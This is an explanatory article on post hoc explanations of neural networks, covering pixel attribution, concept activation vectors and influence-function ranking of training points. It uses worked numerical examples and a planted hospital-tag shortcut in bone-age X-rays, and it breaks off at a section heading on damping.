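# Concept activation vectors and training-point ranking as explanations of neural networks, and how reliable they are compared with pixel attribution

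## What the three kinds of explanation claim

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most networks are too large to understand by reading their contents, so researchers compute post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to inspect directly, but Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that this can be burdensome for someone who already has a model that works well.

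Pixel attribution is a post hoc explanation that scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to an output. For text, it scores each token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. Concept testing measures whether a human idea such as "stripes" affects the output. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their estimated effect on one output. Many writers use "explanation" and "attribution" as synonyms, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from input features, and counts concepts and examples as other kinds of explanation.

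People often use these methods to catch shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a hip-fracture detector whose decisions depended on the type of scanner. They also planted shortcuts on purpose in their own experiments, one of which is simple enough to illustrate all three methods. In it, a network sorts children's hand X-rays into five bone-age classes. Every training X-ray in the pre-puberty class carries a hospital tag, the letters "MGH". The trained network relies on that tag, so pasting it onto an X-ray from another class usually changes the prediction to "pre-puberty".

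Suppose an engineer at another hospital receives this network and each method works as claimed. Pixel attribution on a tagged X-ray gives her a heatmap that is bright over the letters and dark over the bones. Concept testing gives her a score close to 1 for the effect of the concept "hospital tag" on the class "pre-puberty". Training-point ranking gives her a list of training X-rays with tagged ones at the top.

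### Inside the network

The network receives an X-ray as a grid of 299 by 299 grey values, or 89,401 numbers, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by stored weights, adds the results, and typically replaces any negative sum with zero (a step called a ReLU). The weights are the network's parameters and are the same for every X-ray, but the numbers a layer puts out, called its activations, depend on the X-ray. If a layer puts out 1,000 numbers, its activations for an X-ray can be treated as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where the usual geometry of directions and distances applies.

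The final layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, the loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each number the quantity depends on, how fast the quantity rises or falls when that number changes slightly.

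Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The three kinds of explanation apply the same calculus to other pairs of quantities, and differ mostly in which pair the analyst picks. Pixel attribution measures how the class score changes when the pixels change slightly, and shows the result as a heatmap. Concept testing changes the activations instead. An influence function, the best-known tool for ranking training points, estimates how changing the weight of one training example would have changed the trained parameters and, through them, the loss on a test image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related argument that methods for attribution to features, training data and internal components such as neurons share core techniques.

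### Four ways to score pixels

The input gradient is the simplest pixel method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like linear overall, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

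$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The heatmap shows the magnitudes, so its bright pixels are the ones where a small change would move the score most.

These maps tend to look like static, with bright specks scattered over regions that mean nothing to a human eye. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over distances too small to see, and checked by following a single pixel's derivative between two images that look identical to a person. It swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

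$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range produced good-looking maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. They also allowed that the network might really depend on scattered pixels, in which case the specks would be accurate and smoothing would remove real information. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies the same smoothing to maps of training images, still treats that question as open.

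The gradient can also miss an input that affects the output, and averaging gradients over nearby inputs may not fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same could easily happen with the hospital tag. If the tag has already pushed the pre-puberty score onto a plateau, slightly dimming one letter changes nothing, and the plain gradient map may be dark at the spot that decides the outcome.

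Integrated gradients, their replacement, needs a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any input, commonly a black image. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets a credit of 1. The credits of all the pixels always sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the credits. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the X-ray has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit, whatever the network does with it, so the explanation can highlight the white strokes of "MGH" but never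 the black gaps between them.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), modifies backpropagation, which computes gradients by working from the output back towards the input. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at each ReLU that was inactive for the image. The guided version also blocks the signal at a ReLU if it is negative, which discards evidence against the output. The resulting pictures are crisp, but they are no longer gradients, and Springenberg and colleagues describe the result as an "imputed version" of one. When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

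A heatmap is a claim that particular pixels in an image mattered to a particular output. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that such maps show where a model looks but not which concepts it has detected. A bright patch over the tag could mean that the network responds to the letters, or to any small white object in a corner. The score is also not, in general, a causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that gradient methods measure association relative to some reference distribution, and that causal readings need assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state. An easy check for the tag is to erase it and run the network again, but someone has to think of doing so.

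### Encoded and used

Some concepts have no specific location in an image for pixel attribution to highlight. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's score for "doctor", and notes that a concept can be spread over the whole image. A blurred background on an X-ray would be another such concept.

Concept testing handles such cases by examining activations instead of pixels. The analyst defines a concept by collecting examples with and without it, such as X-rays with and without a hospital tag. Kim and colleagues then find a direction in a layer's activation space that points from the examples without the concept towards those with it. This direction is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class score changes when an input's activations move along that direction.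 It is a single number for each X-ray, compared with 89,401 for the pixel gradient. The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive. If 180 out of 200 pre-puberty X-rays had positive sensitivity to the hospital tag, the score would be 0.9.

That score describes a whole class, which a heatmap cannot do. Kim and colleagues imagine heatmaps of two cats, one with brighter ears, and ask how important ears are to "cat" in general. To answer that from heatmaps, a person would have to look through them one by one and form an impression.

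The claim here has two parts, which Schnoor and colleagues treat as separate questions: whether the network encodes the concept, and whether its prediction uses the concept. The accuracy of a simple classifier in separating the two sets of examples by their activations is evidence of encoding, while the sensitivity scores bear on use. A network can easily encode a concept without using it. If a second network had trained on X-rays without planted tags, white letters in a corner would probably still change its early activations enough for a classifier to pick out tagged X-rays with high accuracy, while the bone-age scores would not depend on that change. An analyst who reported the classifier's accuracy as evidence of a shortcut would be wrong about this network. Even saying that a prediction "uses" a concept is a fairly weak claim, since it means only that the class score would rise if the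 activations moved a little in the concept's direction.

### Similar and influential

Training-point ranking explains a prediction by the training examples that influenced it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observed that earlier explanations took the model as given, and they wanted to explain where the model came from. They asked how a prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from the training set. Measuring this change, called the leave-one-out effect, requires retraining the network without the example. The bone-age data contain 12,282 training X-rays, so a complete ranking would take 12,282 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining.

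*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the convention that a positive score means removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means removing it should raise that confidence.

Such a list ranks training images by their effect on the model's prediction, which can differ from how closely they resemble the test image. Koh and Liang show the difference with a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they ranked the training images for a test image of a 7, pixel similarity treated every 7 in the training data as helpful. But many of the 7s were harmful. They were drawn differently enough from the test image that they made the model less inclined to call it a 7, so removing them would improve the prediction. Pixel similarity misses this because it compares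 only the two images, without measuring how training on one changes the model's prediction for the other.

If the network learned the same shortcut from hundreds of X-rays with the hospital tag, deleting any one of them may barely change the output, because the network can still learn the shortcut from the rest. Each example can therefore have a small leave-one-out effect even when the group as a whole determines the prediction. And if the most influential training images for a pre-puberty X-ray are all pre-puberty X-rays, the result looks sound whether the network matched the bones or the letters in the tag. A person still has to notice what the listed images have in common.

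This is one form of a problem that affects all three methods when the engineer doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues describe what she would have to do to find it. With a heatmap, she must choose an X-ray that has a tag, explain the output "pre-puberty" rather than another class, and recognise the bright patch as a fault. Otherwise, she must notice something odd in the maps of untagged X-rays. With concept testing, she has to think of testing "hospital tag" as a concept, because scores for the wrist or finger joints don't test for the tag. With training-point ranking, she has to start from a tagged test image.

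### Three meanings of "reliable"

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible. It is hard to measure because the correct explanation is usually unknown. If a heatmap highlights an empty corner of an X-ray, the network may depend on that corner or the heatmap may be wrong. A popular test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the class score drops, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the method, faults in the model and artefacts of altering the images.

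An explanation method is stable if it gives the same explanation when something that should not matter changes, such as the random images used as the non-concept set or noise too small to see. Schnoor and colleagues warn that TCAV scores can change between reruns of the same analysis, especially for borderline concepts, where an analyst most needs the answer. Stability is of little use by itself, because a method that drew the outline of the hand for every network would be perfectly stable.

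An explanation is useful if people who have it make better decisions than people who don't, for instance by refusing to deploy the network that depends on the tag. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not reveal that dependence to an engineer who only looks at untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues measured usefulness separately, with human participants, because they did not expect a method's scores on their other tests to predict it. Researchers have examined these properties through mathematical proofs, retraining, stability and randomization tests, planted shortcuts, user studies, and applications to real models where nobody knows the true answer.

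## How concept activation vectors are built and tested

Kim and colleagues presented concept activation vectors at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Their method needs a trained network, a class such as "zebra" and some example pictures of a concept such as "striped".

The analyst first chooses a layer, which splits the network in two. The layers up to that point turn an image $x$ into activations $a(x)$, and the remaining layers turn those activations into a score $h_k(a(x))$ for each class $k$, such as $h_{\text{zebra}}(a(x))$ for zebra. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, report 100,352 activations for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and more than a million for a recent classifier. A concept can score differently depending on which layer the analyst chooses.

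Next, the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The photographs don't have to come from the training data, and the network doesn't need a label for stripes. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested different numbers of pictures on three networks and recommend at least 60.

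The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot a + b$, and labels a photograph "striped" if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the weights $w$ form a vector perpendicular to it. The CAV is this vector scaled to length 1, and it points towards the striped side. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original code trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression is another common choice.

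With the CAV $v$ in hand, the analyst computes the concept sensitivity of each image of the class:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of the gradient and the CAV, which is easy to compute by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

### Five zebras

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the boundary between striped and random photographs is the line $2a_1 + a_2 = 5$. The CAV then points along (2, 1). Scaling it to length 1 would divide every sensitivity by the same number and change no signs, so the example skips that step. Five zebra images have these gradients:

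| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 2 | yes |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | yes |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | no |
| E | (0.5, −0.9) | 0.1 | yes |

For image E, the sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.9) = 0.1. With $X_k$ for the set of the class's images, the TCAV score is:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

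Here it is 4/5, because a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for four of the five zebras. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for most images, a score near 0 means that it lowers the class score for most images, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so image E counts as much as image A, although its sensitivity is a twentieth as large. Kim and colleagues chose this count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class, and noted that a different measure could take size into account. With the count, tiny effects can look like large ones. If all five sensitivities were 0.001, the score would be 1, the maximum. If stripes had no effect on the network's output, every sensitivity would be 0, none would count as positive, and the score would be 0, the same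 as for a concept that lowers the zebra score in every image.

Counting signs also means that a small change in the CAV can change the score a lot. Suppose a different set of random photographs had given the CAV (2, 1.2), less than five degrees from (2, 1). The sensitivity of image E would become 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, and the score would fall from 4/5 to 3/5, while the average sensitivity would hardly change. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding random photographs makes the CAV more stable, but not necessarily the score. For this reason, Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function.

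### What the classifier's accuracy shows

The classifier's accuracy is evidence that the layer encodes the concept only if it is measured on photographs the classifier has not seen. When a layer has 100,352 dimensions and there are only 120 training photographs, 60 striped and 60 random, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, whatever the photographs show. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out photographs and found that it was high for colours at every layer of the network, but high for people and objects only at later layers.

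Schmalwasser and colleagues used the same measure to track ResNet50 during training. Accuracy for textures such as "striped" and "polka-dotted" rose along with the network's own accuracy, and both jumped whenever the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to a tenth.

A CAV captures whatever separates the two sets of photographs, so even one with high accuracy may not capture the concept the analyst intended. To check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting new images by how closely their activations line up with the CAV and looking at both ends of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. The images of the class being explained can be ambiguous in a similar way. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that "striped" mattered to the class "ladybug" in the later layers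 of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, and guessed that the stripes were blades of grass.

Some concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, overlap so much that comparing each with random photographs reveals little about how they differ. For these, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate one concept from the other, which gives a relative CAV. They did the same with textures, separating stripes from a mixture of dots and meshes. A high score then means that moving from the other textures towards stripes raises the class score, which is narrower than the claim that stripes matter.

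### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of photographs will produce a CAV, even if both are random. The choice of random set can also change the results considerably. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a CAV for "tail" to retrieve cat pictures from a test set, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. The share of cat pictures it retrieved ranged from 18 to 86 percent. They narrowed the spread by averaging several classifiers and altering the examples to move them further from the boundary.

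Kim and colleagues account for chance by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. They chose 0.5 because random vectors are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their scores should average about that. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are several tests. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

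A single meaningless vector can still score far from 0.5. The network is linear from the layer just before the class scores onward, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image. A CAV's sensitivity therefore has the same sign for every image, and its score is either 0 or 1.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that the t-test is far too lenient. They applied it to concepts and classes that looked unrelated, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark", and every result was significant. They attribute this to the test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Repeating the procedure can hide some of that variation. If all 500 runs use the same 60 concept photographs, those photographs pull every CAV in a similar direction, even if they have nothing in common. The scores can then cluster tightly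 around a value other than 0.5.

Pfau and colleagues instead use a permutation test, which compares the real CAV directly with meaningless ones. The analyst shuffles the "concept" and "non-concept" labels, trains a CAV on the shuffled sets, computes its score, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these meaningless CAVs that score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Combined with a new measure of sensitivity, the test produced no false positives on the aprons and sharks after correction for multiple tests. With Kim and colleagues' sensitivities, it still gave false positives for sharks 60 percent of the time before correction. These rates depend on the assumption that GoogLeNet ignores colour in aprons and texture in sharks, which Pfau and colleagues could not verify.

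### Why the normal vector can miss the concept

A CAV that passes the test may still point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron's activation equals an image's brightness, plus 1 if the image contains stripes, and a second neuron's activation equals the brightness alone. Adding stripes changes only the first neuron, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). But a classifier that used only that neuron would make mistakes, because a bright image without stripes can activate it as much as a dark image with them. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's cancels the brightness, leaving 1 for images with stripes and 0 for images without. The best classifier therefore has the normal vector (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

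If the zebra score depended only on the brightness neuron, with gradient (0, 1), its true sensitivity to stripes would be 0. But the classifier's CAV would give −1 for every image, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes count against "zebra".

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call anything like the brightness here a distractor. Training a classifier means predicting the label from the activations, which rewards using distractors to cancel noise. They reverse the problem and predict the activations from the label. With only two groups of images, the solution is the difference between their average activations:

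$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}$$

In the example, taking the difference of means gives (1, 0) if the striped and random photographs are equally bright on average. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this method to work by Martin in 2019, and Pahde and colleagues call it PatternCAV.

To check it, they needed to know the true direction of a concept, so they made pairs of images that differed only in whether the concept was present. One set paired skin photographs with and without a timestamp. They took the difference in activations between the two images in a pair as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another image classifier, and on all three datasets, PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected, because that is what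 its training optimises.

Pahde and colleagues then tested the TCAV scores on artificial pictures of birds, where each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random. A network that classifies these birds well has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With PatternCAV, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible on VGG16 and a second network, while classifiers' CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. On a third network, every method did equally well. However, they counted distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its own class, was rated as highly as a score of 1.

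The direction of a CAV also matters when engineers use it to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 to rely on a timestamp as a shortcut, then trained it further with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. On test images that all carried a timestamp, accuracy was 28 percent without the penalty, 36 percent with the SVM's CAV and 69 percent with PatternCAV. The difference between the two CAVs was much smaller for ResNet50, at 68 percent with the SVM's CAV and 71 percent with PatternCAV.

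PatternCAV removes distractors only if they are equally common in both sets of photographs. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass and the random ones don't, the difference of means includes grass. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research. They also recommend keeping the classifier's CAV for detecting whether an image contains a concept.

### Speed

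Schmalwasser and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem, the cost of training a classifier for every concept, layer and random set. Their FastCAV subtracts the average over all the photographs from the average over the concept photographs:

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{concept}} + n_{\text{random}}}\left(\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

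The second step is simple algebra, where $n$ is the number of photographs in each set. FastCAV therefore always points in the same direction as PatternCAV and gives the same TCAV scores. The two papers give different reasons for using this direction and compare it with different alternatives.

FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the SVM. For Inception-v3, an image classifier, computing a single CAV took 0.4 seconds instead of 45. FastCAV's CAVs were also more consistent across 30 random sets. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the network, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM.

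Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a drop-in replacement for the SVM and give conditions under which both methods produce the same direction. The most important condition is that activations vary equally in all directions within each set, with no correlation between neurons. The brightness example breaks this condition because the two neurons rise and fall together, so the classifier's normal vector turns away from the difference of means. They measured an average similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9 between the two methods' CAVs, or an angle of 26 to 37 degrees, which is much larger than the five degrees that changed the zebra score. Even so, both methods led to similar conclusions in their GoogLeNet tests, so the difference may often be harmless in practice.

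### A finite step

Concept sensitivity shares a weakness of the pixel gradient: on a plateau it is 0, even if a larger move would change the class score. Robust CAV, from Pfau and colleagues, takes an actual step of length $\alpha$ along the CAV and measures the change:

$$s(x) = h_k\big(a(x) + \alpha v\big) - h_k\big(a(x)\big)$$

They use $\alpha = 10$, and take $h_k$ to be the class probability instead of the raw score.

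The researchers tested Robust CAV on images of lymph node tissue. In the training images, they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that a network could use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction moved, to get each image's true sensitivity. Given two images, Robust CAV picked the more sensitive one 92 percent of the time at an early layer, compared with 45 percent for the original sensitivities, which is no better than guessing. The original method did better at three later layers, where it was right 68 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 91 percent for Robust CAV. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, Robust CAV was right only 64 percent of the time.

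Pfau and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the assumption, shared by all the linear methods, that a concept corresponds to one direction in the layer, the same for every image. Adding stripes to a zebra, a shirt or a sofa should then move the activations the same way each time. A finite step allows for curvature in the layers after the chosen one, but it still goes in a single direction. To test the assumption, they added the concept to many images and measured how much of the resulting change in activations a single direction could reproduce. By their measure, a single direction reproduced 37 to 84 percent of the change for contrast, depending on the layer, and only 24 to 44 percent for textures.

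### Concepts without a single direction

Training a network to separate classes does not necessarily give each concept its own direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. The difference of means also fails, because both groups average to (0, 0) and the CAV is zero.

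Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which can be several separate clusters. They use a kernel, a function that is large when two points are close and small when they are far apart. The region contains the points that are closer, on average, to the concept examples than to the other examples. In practice they train a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which allows a curved boundary. On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, this classifier recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than a linear one, especially in the later layers.

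A region has no normal vector, so there is no direction in which to measure sensitivity. TCAR, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels. TCAR's correlations with that share were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, and TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

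This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR measures whether a concept is present, while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to it. If every pre-puberty X-ray carried the hospital tag, TCAR would be close to 1 even for a network that encodes the tag without using it. Crabbé and van der Schaar limited this problem by choosing concepts closely tied to the classes, such as loops in handwritten digits, which a good network can be expected to use. But an engineer who suspects a shortcut needs to find out whether the network uses the concept.

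### Concepts that nobody named

All these methods need someone to think of the concept first. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, removes that step. As Schmalwasser and colleagues describe it, ACE cuts images of a class into segments of several sizes, so that both small details and large parts can become concepts. It groups similar segments, discards some groups, and ranks the rest by their TCAV scores. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) adds that ACE groups the segments by their activations, and that the centre of each group can serve as its CAV. For the class "lionfish", the highest-ranking group contained striped patches and had a TCAV score of 0.73 using the SVM and 0.78 using FastCAV.

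The review also covers matrix factorization methods, which represent activations as weighted sums of a few directions. With these methods, a segment can contain several concepts, whereas ACE puts each segment in a single group.

On the bone-age X-rays, ACE could put the segments with the letters "MGH" in their own group, and the engineer might notice the tag without having suspected it. ACE can only find concepts that fit inside a segment, so it would miss a relation between distant parts of an image. It also doesn't name the groups, so someone has to look at the segments and decide what they have in common.

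## How training points are ranked by influence

To rank training points, the analyst picks a test example, such as an X-ray that the network labels "pre-puberty", and orders the training examples by their leave-one-out effects on the loss for that X-ray. This does not require anyone to name a concept. Koh and Liang estimated these effects with a formula from robust statistics, the study of how much a few data points can change an estimate. Most later methods try to make that formula computationally feasible for large networks, but several end up estimating a different quantity.

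### From deleting an example to a formula

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example and its label. Suppose training has found the minimum, $\hat\theta$. Koh and Liang change the weight of one example $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$.

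The minimum then moves to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, where the new gradient must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

The gradient of $R$ was also zero at the old minimum. As the parameters move away from it, the gradient grows at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, so for a small shift the first term is about $H\Delta$. In the second term, $\epsilon$ is already small, so using the old parameters makes little difference. Solving for $\Delta$ with $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the shift in the parameters:

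$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss turns this into a change in the test loss:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that deleting $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ was helpful, and a negative score means $z$ was harmful. Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to $z$, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses the deletion version. Many papers also drop the factor $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

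Koh and Liang also differentiate the score with respect to the pixels of the training image, which produces a map of the pixels through which that image affects the test loss. On a tagged training X-ray, such a map might highlight the letters "MGH". With only a list of X-rays, the engineer would have to spot the letters without help.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, assumptions that deep networks usually violate.

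### Three data points

The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single parameter, $\theta$. With training data 1, 2 and 6 and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the average, 3. For a test point of 2, the test loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$, and the predicted change in test loss from deleting a training point is one third of that point's gradient.

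| Deleted point | Gradient, 3 − z | Predicted change in test loss | θ after retraining | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | 3.5 | +0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.67 | 4 | +1.5 |

The formula ranks the points correctly, including a result that a search for similar points would miss. The most helpful training point for predicting 2 is 1, not 2 itself, because $\theta$ is too high and 1 pulls it down harder. But the formula gets the sizes of the influences wrong, for two reasons.

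One error is that the formula underestimates how far $\theta$ moves. It predicts shifts of −1, +0.33 and +0.67, but the real shifts are all 1.5 times as large, because deleting a point leaves only two to determine $\theta$ and the formula is still based on three. With 12,282 examples, the same correction would be less than 0.01%. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard version of the formula for logistic regression, with a denominator that makes this correction.

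The other reason is that the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, although it is a parabola. Deleting 6 moves $\theta$ from 3 to 1.5, past the ideal value of 2, so the loss falls to zero and then rises again, whereas a straight line would keep falling.

The estimates are even less accurate when several points are deleted at once. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, so for points 1 and 2 together the estimated rise in test loss is 1. Retraining on the remaining point gives $\theta = 6$ and raises the test loss by 7.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to reduce this error, and reports that the term brought group scores closer to the true effects in linear models.

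### Why the Hessian is the obstacle

The Hessian was 1 in the three-point example, so it didn't affect the scores. With more parameters, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the curvature of the training loss is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The gradient of the test loss is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 1, so B now ranks higher. Sharp curvature means that moving the parameter would raise the loss on many other training examples, so the parameter moves little when A is removed. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of this resistance.

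The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has 57.6 billion entries for a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ for a language model with 52 billion. Inverting a matrix takes many more operations than writing out its entries.

Koh and Liang avoid writing it down. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector at roughly the cost of a gradient, without ever building the matrix. They use that operation to approximate $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss, by repeating one step:

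$$r_j = v + (I - H)\, r_{j-1}$$

With one parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the successive values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on approach the correct answer of 2. The analyst runs this calculation once per test example and then needs only one gradient and one inner product for each training example. To save time, each step can estimate $H$ from one random training example instead of all of them.

The repetition often takes thousands of steps, and it fails if the loss curves downwards in some direction, which is common when training stops before reaching a minimum. With $H = -0.1$, the values (1, 2.1, 3.31, ...) grow without limit.

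### Damping and Kronecker factors

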